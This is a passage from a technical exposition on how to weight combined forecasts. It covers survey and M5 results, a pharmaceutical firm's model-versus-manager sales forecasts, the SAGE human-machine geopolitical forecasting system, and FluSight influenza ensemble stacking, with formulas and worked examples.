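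These are the most consistent gains over the average in Su and colleagues' survey test, and neither kind of information produced them alone. Leaving out extreme forecasts had helped by less than 1%, and weights based on past accuracy had mostly made things worse. The weights also depend on the situation in a limited sense, because they change with the current spread of forecasts. The method doesn't need a separate set of weights for each situation, since it tunes only $\lambda$.

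Past accuracy was more useful in the M5 sales data, where every team had a complete record. Su and colleagues suggest that the survey's changing membership makes past performance a less reliable guide. In the M5 data, the weights with one common correlation reduced the error of the equal-weight average by 2.3% with 15 teams and 4.2% with 50. Su and colleagues' own method improved on the average by 2.3% with five teams and 6.2% with 50, and its penalty for departing from the past weights generally had more influence as the number of teams grew.

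## Drug sales: one statistical model and about fifty managers

A company that forecasts its own sales often has just two sources to weight, a statistical model and the manager who knows the local market, and every product adds a new case each month. That makes weights much easier to fit than in a survey of economists. Franses and Legerstee, in *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009), studied a large pharmaceutical firm based in the Netherlands. (An SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is one product in one form and pack size.)

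A software package at headquarters forecast monthly sales one to twelve months ahead. It used only past sales, and it chose and estimated its model again every month. Nearly fifty managers in 37 countries received these forecasts, knowing that they reflected only past sales, and then submitted their own. The data run from October 2004 to October 2006 and cover 10 to 85 products per country. Where a country had two managers, Franses and Legerstee treated them as one.

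One month ahead, the managers' forecasts were higher than the model's in 56% of cases, although the model was too low only about half the time. A year ahead, their forecasts no longer tended to be higher. The managers' one-month changes to the model's forecasts were in the right direction in 60% of cases and in the wrong direction in 36%. Upward changes were in the wrong direction more often (41%) than downward ones (33%).

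### What a weight measures when the manager has seen the model's forecast

The two forecasts in this firm are not separate opinions, because each manager started with the model's forecast in hand. Write $m$ for the model's forecast, $A$ for the manager's adjustment to it and $b$ for the manager's combination weight. The combined forecast is then

$$(1-b)\,m + b\,(m + A) = m + bA .$$

The weight is the share of the adjustment that the firm keeps. With $y$ for the outcome, the share that minimises the squared error over past cases is

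$$\hat b = \frac{\sum A\,(y - m)}{\sum A^2} ,$$

which is the regression from the first section with the adjustment as the difference between the forecasts. A weight of 1 means that the adjustments were about the right size, and a weight of 0.5 means that they would have worked better at half the size. At 0 the firm should ignore them.

A weight of 1 on the manager's forecast therefore doesn't mean the model is worthless, since the manager may have relied on it heavily. A well-informed manager who overreacts to good information can also get a low weight. Legerstee adds, in *Evaluating Econometric Models and Expert Intuition*, that how much managers depend on the model's forecast varies with the level and volatility of sales and the forecast horizon.

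Franses and Legerstee found the weights by search instead of regression. For each country and horizon, they tried every weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one with the lowest root mean squared error across the country's products. This gives the same weight as the regression to the nearest 0.05, except that the weight cannot go below 0 or above 1.

Each of the 37 countries has one weight for each of the twelve horizons, for a total of 444. In 89% of cases, the best weight was strictly between 0 and 1, so a combination beat both the model and the manager. The manager's forecast alone was best in 5% of cases and the model's alone in 6%. The manager's average weight was 0.49 one month ahead and between 0.45 and 0.51 at every horizon.

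Franses and Legerstee chose and judged the weights on the same cases, so the combination could not do worse than either forecast alone, but the counts are still informative. If the adjustments had been pure noise, $\hat b$ would have been negative about half the time, and the search would have picked the model alone in about half of the cases instead of 6%. If the managers had adjusted by the right amount, $\hat b$ would have exceeded 1 about half the time, and the search would have picked the manager alone in far more than 5% of cases. Most managers evidently had useful information that was missing from the model, but adjusted too much. The 444 results are not independent, though, because the same managers and products recur at every horizon.

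Franses and Legerstee do not report how much combining the forecasts reduced the error, but they describe the curve of error against weight as only slightly parabolic. The best weight lowers the model's mean squared error by $\hat b^2$ times the mean squared adjustment, so the gain is small unless the adjustments are large. Suppose the model's typical error is 20 packs and the typical adjustment is 10. Keeping half of each adjustment lowers the mean squared error from 400 to 375 and the typical error from 20 packs to 19.4.

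The weights also indicate who was more accurate. The error curve is symmetric around its lowest point, so a manager beats the model only when the manager's best weight is above one half. For forecasts one month ahead, that weight was above one half in 15 countries, below it in 18, and exactly one half in four. Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, similarly found that experts making pharmaceutical forecasts in 35 countries at best matched the model and more often did worse, because they gave their own contribution too much weight.

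### Separate weights for each manager

The weights averaged about one half but varied widely between managers. For forecasts one month ahead, two managers had a weight of 1, two had a weight of 0, and only 12 of the 37 had weights between 0.4 and 0.6. There seem to be enough data to fit a separate weight for each manager. Even a country with ten products could supply up to 250 one-month forecasts, and by the formula in the previous section, fitting one weight to that many would add only about 0.4% to the error variance. The actual increase is probably larger, because the search did not scale errors by sales volume, so a country's best-selling products can dominate the fit.

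Some of the fitted weights are clearly unreliable. One manager's weight was 0.10 for forecasts four months ahead and 1.00 for forecasts five months ahead. Another's was 0.80, 0.10 and 0.90 at four, five and six months. Real skill is unlikely to change that much from one horizon to the next. A third manager's weight stayed between 0.25 and 0.30 at all twelve horizons. Franses and Legerstee did not test the weights on later months, which would have separated lasting differences from chance.

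They tried to predict the weights from what the firm knew about each manager. Their regression started with age, years in the job, the squares of both, gender, the number of products, the share of adjustments in the wrong direction and the share of forecasts left unchanged. They then repeatedly removed the weakest variable until the rest were significant at the 10% level.

They conclude that experience and modest deviation from the model are both associated with a higher weight for the manager. The evidence for experience comes from age, since years in the job dropped out as a predictor at every horizon. Age mattered only for forecasts up to five months ahead, and the manager's weight was highest at around 40. The rounded coefficients for three months ahead imply a weight of roughly 0.54 at age 40, 0.37 at 25 and 0.28 at 60. Age explained only 8% of the variation in weights at that horizon.

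"Modest deviation" is also a loose description, because no variable measured the size of the adjustments. Managers who more often adjusted in the wrong direction had lower weights at four of the twelve horizons. One month ahead, a share of wrong-direction adjustments ten percentage points higher went with a weight 0.22 lower. This is partly arithmetic, since adjustments in the wrong direction reduce $\hat b$. Managers who more often left the forecast alone had lower weights at three of the longer horizons. An unchanged forecast has $A = 0$ and adds nothing to either sum in the formula, so that result can't be arithmetic. It must reflect chance or something else about managers who seldom adjust. With eight variables, twelve horizons and only 37 countries, some results will pass a 10% threshold by chance, and at four horizons no variable passed it.

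### Bracketing

Two forecasts bracket the outcome when it falls between them. The term comes from *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006), which found that people often wrongly believe that an average of two estimates is no more accurate than the average judge. The table shows what happens when the model forecasts 100 and the manager forecasts 120, for an average of 110. The shares are for the drug firm's one-month-ahead forecasts.

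| Manager's adjustment | Share of cases | Example outcome | Model's error | Manager's error | Error of the average | Best share of the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not far enough | 33% | 130 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Right direction, past the outcome (bracketing) | 26% | 108 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Wrong direction | 36% | 95 | 5 | 25 | 15 | −0.25 |

Without bracketing, the average forecast's error equals the mean of the two sources' errors, 20 in the first row and 15 in the last. With bracketing, the errors partly cancel, as they did for the airline in July, and the average forecast misses by 2 while the two sources have a mean error of 10. Even with bracketing, the better source can beat the average forecast. If the outcome were 102, the model would miss by 2 and the average forecast by 8. The average forecast beats both sources only when the outcome falls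 in the middle half of the gap between them, here between 105 and 115.

By contrast, averaging reduces the mean squared error of these two sources by 100 in every row, whether or not they bracket the outcome, as the identity in the first section implies. Bracketing still affects which weight is best. The fitted weight $\hat b$ is a weighted average of the last column over all past cases, with larger adjustments counting more. Bracketed cases always contribute a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers average one half if the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between the two forecasts. The other cases contribute numbers above 1 or below 0, which may cancel out for one manager but not for another. The more often the forecasts bracket the outcome, the less these other cases can move the weight away from one half.

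Franses and Legerstee tested this by regressing the squared distance between each country's best weight and 0.5 on its share of bracketed forecasts, leaving out one country as an outlier. For forecasts one month ahead, the estimates imply that the best weight is typically about 0.31 away from 0.5 when 20% of forecasts bracket the outcome, and about 0.14 away when 35% do. The relationship was significant at one to five months ahead and at eleven and twelve, but absent at six to ten. Even when it was significant, bracketing explained at most 16% of the variation. A firm can't know in advance which outcomes will fall between the forecasts, so it can only use how often they did in a manager's past record.

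### Half model, half manager

The rule of giving each source half the weight comes from Blattberg and Hoch (1990), *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*. They combined simple database models with managers' judgement in five business forecasting situations, and the combination beat both inputs in all five. Its R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for, was on average 0.09 higher than that of the better single input. This 16% relative gain implies that R² rose from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. The figures come from cross-validation, a form of out-of-sample test, so they are stronger evidence for combining than the counts from the drug firm. Blattberg and Hoch assessed the fixed half-and-half rule separately.

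The drug firm's average weight supports the rule as a default for a manager with no record. The rule is also fairly safe. If a manager's best weight is $b$, using one half instead raises the mean squared error by $(b - \tfrac12)^2$ times the mean squared adjustment. In the example with a typical error of 20 packs and a typical adjustment of 10, keeping half of a worthless adjustment raises the mean squared error only from 400 to 425.

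But the rule was meant for independent forecasts. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) points out that when the manager has seen the model's forecast, the rule just halves every adjustment. This helps managers who overreact but hurts those who stay too close to the model.

Fildes and colleagues tested this on three manufacturers, of pharmaceuticals, food and household products, which forecast monthly, and a retailer that forecast weekly. In all four companies, staff reviewed a statistical forecast and could change it. The researchers compared the half-and-half rule with a regression of sales on the statistical forecast and the adjustment. They fitted the regression separately for each company and for upward and downward adjustments, using about the first 80% of each company's data and keeping the rest for testing. The table gives the mean and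 then the median absolute percentage error on the test data.

| Adjustments | Statistical forecast | Managers' forecast | Half and half | Fitted regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3 / 21.0 | 42.5 / 21.7 | 38.1 / 18.1 | 32.9 / 18.9 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6 / 19.2 | 29.8 / 18.3 | 49.3 / 16.9 | 28.6 / 18.4 |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3 / 26.1 | 47.7 / 41.8 | 38.5 / 31.1 | 27.4 / 21.1 |
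| Retailer, downward | 35.2 / 28.0 | 23.6 / 19.4 | 27.8 / 23.2 | 18.9 / 11.8 |

The retailer's upward adjustments made its forecasts less accurate. Halving them helped, but ignoring them would have helped more. Its downward adjustments improved the forecasts, and halving them lost part of that benefit. The fitted regression was the most accurate method for both upward and downward adjustments. Its coefficients need not sum to one, so some of its advantage may come from correcting bias.

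The manufacturers' results are less clear, because the regression had a lower mean error than half and half but a higher median error. The means are also hard to trust. On a common set of cases, the mean absolute error of an average of two forecasts cannot exceed the average of their mean absolute errors. For downward adjustments that limit is 41.2%, but the figure in the table is 49.3%. Fildes and colleagues removed extreme errors before averaging, and they may have removed different cases for different methods.

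The direction of an adjustment is known when the manager makes it, so setting weights by direction is a very easy way to make them depend on the situation. There are only two situations, and each had well over a thousand past cases for both the manufacturers and the retailer. Adjustments also differ in reliability between the two. At the retailer, 51% of upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, against 21% of downward ones. Fildes and colleagues attribute much of this bias to staff who confused forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock. The manufacturers had a smaller gap, 34% against 28%, similar to the one at the drug firm. Franses and Legerstee's single weight for each manager averages over the difference between upward and downward adjustments.

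Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed around 147,000 company forecasts from six studies and also found that the direction of an adjustment mattered. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while downward adjustments usually helped, especially when they were large. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. The study found little sign that the forecasters made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. Franses and Legerstee (2007), in *Dynamics of expert adjustment to model-based forecast*, had found that experts' adjustments mainly followed their earlier adjustments and the model's past errors, so the experts may have counted past sales twice.

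A statistical correction for bias improved the adjusted forecasts in the 2025 analysis, but past data cannot show how managers would respond to such a correction. In the study of four companies, Fildes and colleagues warned that forecasters might put in less effort or distort their forecasts to pre-empt it. A manager who knows that the firm keeps half of every adjustment can double the next one, and the weight fitted to the old adjustments would then be wrong.

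## The SAGE tournament system: weighting people and models with few resolved questions

The companies in the previous section had hundreds or thousands of past cases to learn from. A tournament about world events starts with almost none, because nothing can be learned from a question until its outcome is known. SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events) combined people's forecasts with those of statistical models under these conditions. A team led by the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute built it for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

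*HFC Proposers' Day* (Goldstein, 2016) presented IARPA's plans to prospective teams. Some hybrids would use people for one type of question and models for another, while others would average the two on the same question. Switching between people and models is an extreme case of letting weights depend on the situation, since each source gets a weight of 0 or 1. Goldstein expected 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as in IARPA's previous tournament, so that teams would have to use human effort sparingly.

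*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports on the season from April to November 2019, which had 398 questions on subjects such as battle deaths, flu cases and oil prices, each with two to five possible answers. SAGE had 547 forecasters and the control group had 538, all from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The control group used a separate platform with no charts of past data and no model forecasts. SAGE showed charts to all its forecasters where data existed, and model forecasts to about two thirds of them, chosen at random.

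About 45% of the questions concerned a quantity with a clear historical record, such as an interest rate. For these, SAGE's software read the question, found the data, fitted a time-series model and converted its forecast into a probability for each answer. The rules prohibited building models by hand, and new data sources sometimes arrived with a couple of hours' notice. Human forecasters saw the output of an automated ARIMA model. For the final combination, SAGE used an ensemble that could draw on ARIMA, a small neural network or feature-based model averaging, which weights several statistical models according to the features of the series. The tools for the other 55% of questions either covered very few of them or were not very accurate.

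### The cold-start problem

A system that learns from past performance has nothing to learn from when it begins. This cold-start problem lasted for much of the competition. Questions stayed open for 87 days on average, more than a third of the competition, but SAGE had to submit forecasts from the day each question appeared. New types of question also kept arriving, and nobody knew whether people or models would be more accurate on each.

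The shortage of resolved questions even made it hard to choose a statistical model. The accuracy of the team's 28 candidate models varied so much from question to question that their ranking became stable only late in the season. Simple models tended to do better than complex ones designed for particular topics.

The number of human forecasts was unpredictable too. A question might receive only a handful on a given day or, in extreme cases, none at all while it was open. A weight that suited a crowd of 100 could be badly wrong for a crowd of two.

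### How SAGE combined the forecasts

At any time, SAGE first discarded all but the most recent 40% of the human forecasts on a question, then gave less weight to the older ones that remained.

It then adjusted the weights for skill, giving more to forecasters who had better records, updated often in small steps, or wrote longer explanations with more sources and numbers. Updates and explanations can be observed before any question resolves, so they are especially useful when forecasters have little or no track record.

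SAGE then recalibrated the forecasts. Individuals tend to be overconfident, so SAGE moved their probabilities towards the middle. An average of many people's probabilities tends to be too close to the middle, so SAGE generally moved the average towards 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremizing. *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2020) describes a common method, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant. A constant of 1.5 changes a probability of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) to 0.89 (8 to 1), while a constant of 0.5 changes it to 0.67 (2 to 1).

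Each team could submit up to 100 versions of its forecasts in parallel, 40 of them official. In the most accurate official version of SAGE, the forecasters' weights grew more unequal as the season went on. This resembles shrinkage towards equal weights, where the best share for the fitted weights also rises as past cases accumulate. Early in the season, this version's recalibration moved the crowd's average towards the middle, and by the end it moved the average slightly towards the extremes.

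The last step was to add the models. SAGE's initial method gave a model a fixed fraction of the crowd's weight, such as a quarter. The best version instead counted a model's forecast as equal to eight forecasters of average skill on time-series questions, and to four on other questions, where the models were less sophisticated. Write $k$ for this number and $H$ for the total weight of the human forecasts, measured in average forecasters. Then

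$$\text{model's share} = \frac{k}{k+H} .$$

On a time-series question with 24 equally weighted human forecasts, the model gets 8/32 of the weight, or 25%. With only two human forecasts, it gets 8/10, or 80%.

| Equally weighted human forecasts | Model's share, time-series question ($k=8$) | Model's share, other question ($k=4$) | Model's share at a quarter of the crowd's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
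| 2 | 80% | 67% | 20% |
| 8 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 24 | 25% | 14% | 20% |
| 100 | 7% | 4% | 20% |

The model's share also rises when the human forecasts are old or come from people with poor records, because both reduce $H$. The weights therefore vary with the situation, but the rule has only two settings, 8 and 4. The team chose its initial weights by backcasting, or running the system on questions with known outcomes. A separate setting for each topic would have required enough resolved questions on that topic.

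Inverse-variance weights can justify this kind of rule, since they would count the model as eight people if its error variance were one eighth of an average person's. But these weights ignore correlations, and people's errors are correlated, as in the surveys of economists. Each additional person therefore improves the crowd's average less than the rule assumes, so the rule may give the model too little weight when the crowd is large.

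### What the models added

The best official version of SAGE had a mean Brier score of 0.3065, against 0.3398 for the best version of the control. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, the programme's official page, reports a 10% improvement over the human-only baseline. The competition added up the squared errors for all possible answers, so its scores range from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no question, they are twice those in the first section. When the answers had a natural order, a different version of the score penalised near misses less.

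Benjamin and colleagues used backcasting to divide up the gap of 0.0333. Applying SAGE's human-aggregation method to the control group's forecasts produced about 31% of it. Adding SAGE's own forecasters brought this to 97%, and adding the models at the aggregation stage produced the remaining 3%. The human-aggregation method differed mainly in extremizing less, especially early in the season, so much of the first 31% may come from recalibration rather than better weights.

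SAGE's own forecasters account for about two thirds of the gap, but their contribution is harder to interpret. Adding them doubled the crowd to 1,085 people, about a third of whom had access to model forecasts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more people, and some from the models' influence on people's forecasts.

On the questions covered by SAGE's strongest model, crowds that could see model forecasts had Brier scores 6% lower than crowds that could not. Adding the model at the aggregation stage reduced the score by another 2% to 3%. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own. Among individual forecasters, only skilled ones benefited from seeing the models.

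Beger and Ward studied the previous season in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (2018). They found that seeing a chart slightly improved people's forecasts, while seeing a model's forecast slightly worsened them. Both effects were small compared with the differences between individual forecasters. That season's system had more bugs and data problems, so the results do not rule out a benefit in 2019, but they are another reason to treat the 6% with caution.

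People who see a model's forecast may include some of it in their own, as the drug firm's managers did. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much by comparing SAGE forecasters who saw model forecasts with others who saw only charts. It treated each forecast as a weighted average of the model's forecast and the person's prior belief, and found an average weight of 14% on the model. If all 24 people in the example had given the model that much weight, its total influence would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.14, or about 36%, instead of the 25% the rule assigns.

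The size of the crowd may explain why adding the models at the end made so little difference. The two groups together made about 384 forecasts per question. When an average question closed, the most recent 40% would be about 154 forecasts. If these had equal weights, the model's share would be 8/162, or 5%. The lower weights on older forecasts would raise that share, but it is unclear by how much.

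The models' accuracy might have justified giving them more weight. Benjamin and colleagues found that, on 153 questions, two of the simple models were only slightly less accurate than the best combination of forecasts from the 190 SAGE forecasters who saw charts but no models. The two-source formula gives equal weights to sources with equal mean squared errors. However, the best version of SAGE drew on a much larger crowd, which may have been more accurate than those 190 people.

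The models were more useful when there were fewer human forecasters. When Benjamin and colleagues deleted the forecasts of randomly chosen people, including the models protected the combined forecast against the resulting loss of accuracy. Counting the model as a fixed number of average forecasters automatically gives it more weight as the crowd shrinks. On a time-series question, where the model counts as eight forecasters, its share rises from 25% to 57% if the number of equally weighted human forecasts falls from 24 to 6. Benjamin and colleagues consider this the system's main advantage, because it allows the same number of people to cover more questions.

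### Predicting where models beat people

Models and people had similar average accuracy in the 153-question comparison, but they did well on different questions. Across questions, the correlation between the Brier scores of the best simple model and the human benchmark was only 0.3. Brier scores reflect the size of the errors, whereas the two-source formula uses the correlation between the errors themselves. The low correlation suggests that the team could have gained a lot by giving more weight to whichever source would do better on each question, if they could predict which one would.

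Beger and Ward compared average Brier scores on 49 questions from the 2018 season, which they divided into 14 groups, mostly by data source. The table shows the groups in which they found that the models did consistently better or worse than both paid forecasters from Mechanical Turk and unpaid volunteers.

| Subject | Questions | Models | Paid forecasters | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence and protest, more than two answers | 4 | 0.371 | 0.554 | 0.790 |
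| Killings by Boko Haram | 2 | 0.355 | 0.504 | 0.648 |
| Hacking incidents | 2 | 0.231 | 0.321 | 0.517 |
| Political violence and protest, two answers | 7 | 0.611 | 0.533 | 0.396 |
| Oil production | 5 | 0.283 | 0.222 | 0.209 |
| Food prices | 3 | 0.386 | 0.220 | 0.121 |
| Financial series | 2 | 0.580 | 0.488 | 0.290 |

The models did best on counts of events, which people could reproduce only by processing a large dataset. They did worse on food prices, financial series and oil production, and for oil they sometimes used inaccurate data. On political violence and protest, they did well on some questions and poorly on others, depending on the number of possible answers. Beger and Ward suggest that this may reflect how the software turned a time series into probabilities. They also warn that the differences between groups of questions may be due to chance, because each group was small. The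 human scores are averages for individual forecasts, so the models' lead over a combined crowd would have been smaller.

With more questions in 2019, Benjamin and colleagues examined many features of the questions and their data, separately and together, but found no group of questions on which either people or models were consistently better. SAGE's overall accuracy depended on the format of the answers but not on topic, region or duration. Separate weights for each topic or region would probably have fitted mostly noise.

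Late in the season, the team had enough resolved questions to try a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They used it to look for model forecasts that would do clearly worse than giving every answer the same probability, and for ones that would beat the best human combination.

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well such a method separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Out of sample, the random forest reached 0.69 for the bad forecasts but only 0.60 for those that would beat the human combination.

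The bad forecasts may have been easier to detect because many came from poor data. Benjamin and colleagues think the random forest might have been good enough to filter out likely bad forecasts if the competition had continued. This filter would have added a third possible weight, zero, to SAGE's rule. They also regret trying to cover as many questions as possible, because this meant using unsuitable data that often produced extreme forecasts.

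### Learned weights

SAGE also tested more complex aggregators, some of which used machine learning. Their inputs included statistics about the crowd's forecasts and the wording of questions and people's explanations. Most were less accurate than the simpler method. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of training data. Few questions resolved early in the season, the data sources differed in format and frequency, and the team had to retrain the aggregators when new sources arrived.

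According to the formula for the error added by fitting weights, fitting a regression with 20 free weights to 40 resolved questions would raise the error variance at least 50% above the lowest achievable. The formula does not apply directly to machine-learning methods, which have other ways to limit overfitting, but they too need more data as they become more flexible.

Benjamin and colleagues name one exception, the anchor attention method that Huang and colleagues developed. It is a neural network that computes a weight for each forecast from the question, the forecaster and the time. The network represents the question's wording and the current date as a list of numbers, $A$, and each forecast, together with its forecaster and other features, as another list, $K_i$. The weight on forecast $i$ is

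$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(A \cdot K_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(A \cdot K_j/\sqrt d)} ,$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists and $A \cdot K_i$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The weights are positive and sum to one. Questions with similar wording have similar lists, so a forecaster who did well on past exchange-rate questions can get more weight on a new one. The network applies these weights to learned summaries of the forecasts and then converts the result into probabilities. It can therefore recalibrate as well as weight, and its accuracy does not come from the weights alone.

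Huang and colleagues tested the network on 375 questions with forecasts from 2,240 people and three models. Its mean Brier score was 0.251, against 0.304 for the best of the simpler methods, which weighted forecasts by recency and past accuracy and then extremized the result. In a separate test using only questions with both human and model forecasts, the network scored 0.297 with people alone, 0.318 with models alone and 0.290 with both. Adding the models lowered the score by about 2%, similar to the gain from adding models at the aggregation stage in 2019. Adding the models did not help when the network had no information about who had made each forecast.

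These results come from five-fold cross-validation, in which the network trains on four fifths of the questions and forecasts the rest, five times over. Each time, it had about 300 resolved questions to learn from, whereas it would have had none at the start of a live tournament. Some of those 300 may also have resolved after the questions it was forecasting.

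## Seasonal influenza: how finely to divide the weights

SAGE's team had too few resolved questions to fit separate weights for each topic. Influenza provides more data because forecasters predict the same quantities every winter. Since 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run the annual FluSight challenge. Teams forecast the percentage of doctor's visits that involve influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. They submit new forecasts every week from November to May for 11 regions (ten groups of states and the country as a whole).

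Each region has seven targets. Four are short-term forecasts of the percentage one, two, three and four weeks after the latest published figure. Because publication takes about two weeks, the one-week-ahead forecast is for the previous week. The other three targets are season-wide: the week the outbreak starts, the week it peaks and the height of the peak.

In March 2017, four research groups formed the FluSight Network to test whether weights fitted to past accuracy could beat the CDC's equal-weight average. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) reports the results. The groups contributed 21 models, nine of them from the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University. Seven models simulated how infection spreads through a population, most of the others were statistical, and two repeated the usual pattern for the time of year. The groups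 ran every model on the seven seasons from 2010/11 to 2016/17, using as far as possible only the data forecasters would have had at the time.

### Stacking probability distributions

The FluSight forecasts are probability distributions. For a short-term target, a model gives a probability to every interval of 0.1 percentage points from 0% to 13%, and to one last interval for anything higher. The Network combined the models by averaging the probabilities in each interval. If $f_m(z)$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to the value $z$, and $w_m$ is its weight, the combined probability is

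$$f(z) = \sum_m w_m f_m(z), \qquad w_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_m w_m = 1 .$$

Convex weights ensure that the result is a valid distribution. The Network used stacking, meaning it looked for the weights with the best average log score on forecasts for seasons the models had not been trained on.

Reich and colleagues leave out the minus sign in the log score, so higher is better, and then convert the average back into a probability. This forecast score, as they call it, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to what happened. For example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 produce a forecast score of 0.4, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5. Under the CDC's rules, a model got credit for all the probability it placed within half a percentage point of the true value, or within a week of the true date.

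The Network searched for these weights with a method called expectation-maximisation. McAndrew and Reich (2019), in *Adaptively stacking ensembles for influenza forecasting with incomplete data*, set out its steps. It starts from equal weights. For each past forecast $t$, with outcome $z_t$, it works out what share of the combined probability came from each model:

$$r_{mt} = \frac{w_m f_m(z_t)}{\sum_k w_k f_k(z_t)} .$$

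Each model's new weight is its average share over all $N$ past forecasts:

$$w_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t r_{mt} .$$

The two steps repeat until the weights stop changing. No round can lower the log score on the past forecasts. The method also can't get stuck on a second-best solution, because the score has only one peak.

For example, suppose model A gave probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 to what happened in three past weeks, while model B gave 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. With equal weights, A's shares are 0.67, 0.20 and 0.83, so its new weight is their average, 0.57. The next round raises it to 0.61, and it settles at 0.72. Model B keeps a weight of 0.28 because it did much better than A in the second week.

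### Five ways to divide the weights

The Network specified five schemes before it compared any results. The simplest gave all 21 models equal weights. The second used a single fitted set of weights for all targets and regions. The other three used separate fitted sets for the two types of target (short-term and season-wide), for each of the seven targets, and for each of the 77 combinations of target and region. Each fitted set has 20 free weights.

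Reich and colleagues tested the schemes by fitting the weights to six seasons and scoring the forecasts for the seventh, leaving out each season in turn. The fourth column of the table shows how many season-wide outcomes were used to fit each set of weights.

| Scheme | Sets of weights | Free weights | Season-wide outcomes per set | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | none fitted | 0 | – | below 0.400 |
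| One set for everything | 1 | 20 | 198 | 0.400 |
| By type of target | 2 | 40 | 198 | 0.406 |
| By target | 7 | 140 | 66 | 0.404 |
| By target and region | 77 | 1,540 | 6 | 0.400 |

Reich and colleagues show the equal-weight score only as a point on a graph, but they report that the fitted schemes beat it.

The middle scheme probably won because it made the most important division, between short-term and season-wide targets. Different models did well on the two kinds of target, so a single set of weights has to compromise. When the Network fitted the weights for 2017/18, one of Delphi's statistical models received 42% of the short-term weight, while the largest season-wide weight, 26%, went to a model from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Dividing further by target adds 100 free weights, partly to distinguish between forecasts two and three weeks ahead, even though the same models are likely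 to do well at both. Dividing by region as well adds another 1,400. Each region has only one peak per season, so the finest scheme fitted 20 free weights for the peak week in New England to just six peaks, although it had many weekly forecasts of each.

The formula in the section on surveys for the loss from fitting weights has a counterpart for the log score. With $K$ models and $n$ past forecasts, fitting worsens the expected average log score by about $(K-1)/(2n)$. Six seasons provide at most about 200 weekly forecasts for one target in one region. Fitting 20 free weights to them would worsen the log score by 0.05, which would lower the forecast score by 5%. The true loss is likely to be smaller, because requiring weights to be zero or more removes most of the models. In the weights for 2017/18, only eight models had more than negligible weight for short-term targets, and only six for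 season-wide ones. With eight models, seven weights are free and the loss is about 2%, similar to the difference between 0.406 and 0.400. These estimates are rough, because consecutive weeks are similar and provide less information than 200 independent cases would.

The winning scheme gave only 1.5% more probability to what happened than the worst fitted scheme, and 0.5% more than the scheme with separate weights for each target. The Network's announcement of the project, *flusight ensemble* (Nick, 2017), describes the four fitted schemes as little different from one another. The results are stronger evidence that 1,500 extra weights bring no benefit than they are that two sets of weights are better than one or seven.

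The advantage of fitted weights over equal weights is better established. Testing by leaving out one season at a time lets later seasons influence the weights for earlier ones, which is impossible in live forecasting. McAndrew and Reich avoided this by fitting a single set of weights only to earlier seasons, and those weights still beat equal weights over the seven seasons from 2011/12 to 2017/18. Wattanachit, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Combination Methods to Create Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts for Seasonal Influenza*, did the same for short-term targets with 27 models over three seasons. The equal-weight average was the worst of the six methods they compared.

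This is the opposite of the usual result for surveys of economists, and the choice of sources helps to explain it. Qian and colleagues argued that equal weights do well in surveys because weak forecasters have already dropped out. The flu models had not been screened this way. Some of the 27 models were near-copies of each other, and one gave the same probability to every possible value. The flu forecasters also had far more data, since every season added outcomes for 11 regions.

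### Averaged distributions are too wide

Finer weights also leave one fault of averaged distributions uncorrected. Suppose that two models' distributions have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The variance of their weighted average is

$$w\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)\sigma_2^2 + w(1-w)(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 .$$

The last term also appears in the identity for squared errors in the first section, but with a minus sign. Disagreement between the models therefore makes the centre of the combined distribution more accurate, but also widens the distribution. If the uncertainty in each model's forecast is correct, the combined distribution is too wide.

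For instance, suppose that both models have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, that this matches their actual errors, and that their means are 2 points apart. With equal weights, the combined distribution has a variance of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25, or a standard deviation of 1.8. The expected squared error of its mean is 2.25 − 1 = 1.25, or a typical error of only 1.1.

Wattanachit and colleagues corrected this by recalibrating the combined distribution while fitting the weights. They passed its cumulative probabilities through a beta distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters that can move probability from the tails towards the middle. This improved the average log score from 3.06 to 3.03 (lower is better), so the combination gave about 3% more probability to the correct interval. A more flexible version, with two such curves and two sets of weights for each target, reached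 3.02.

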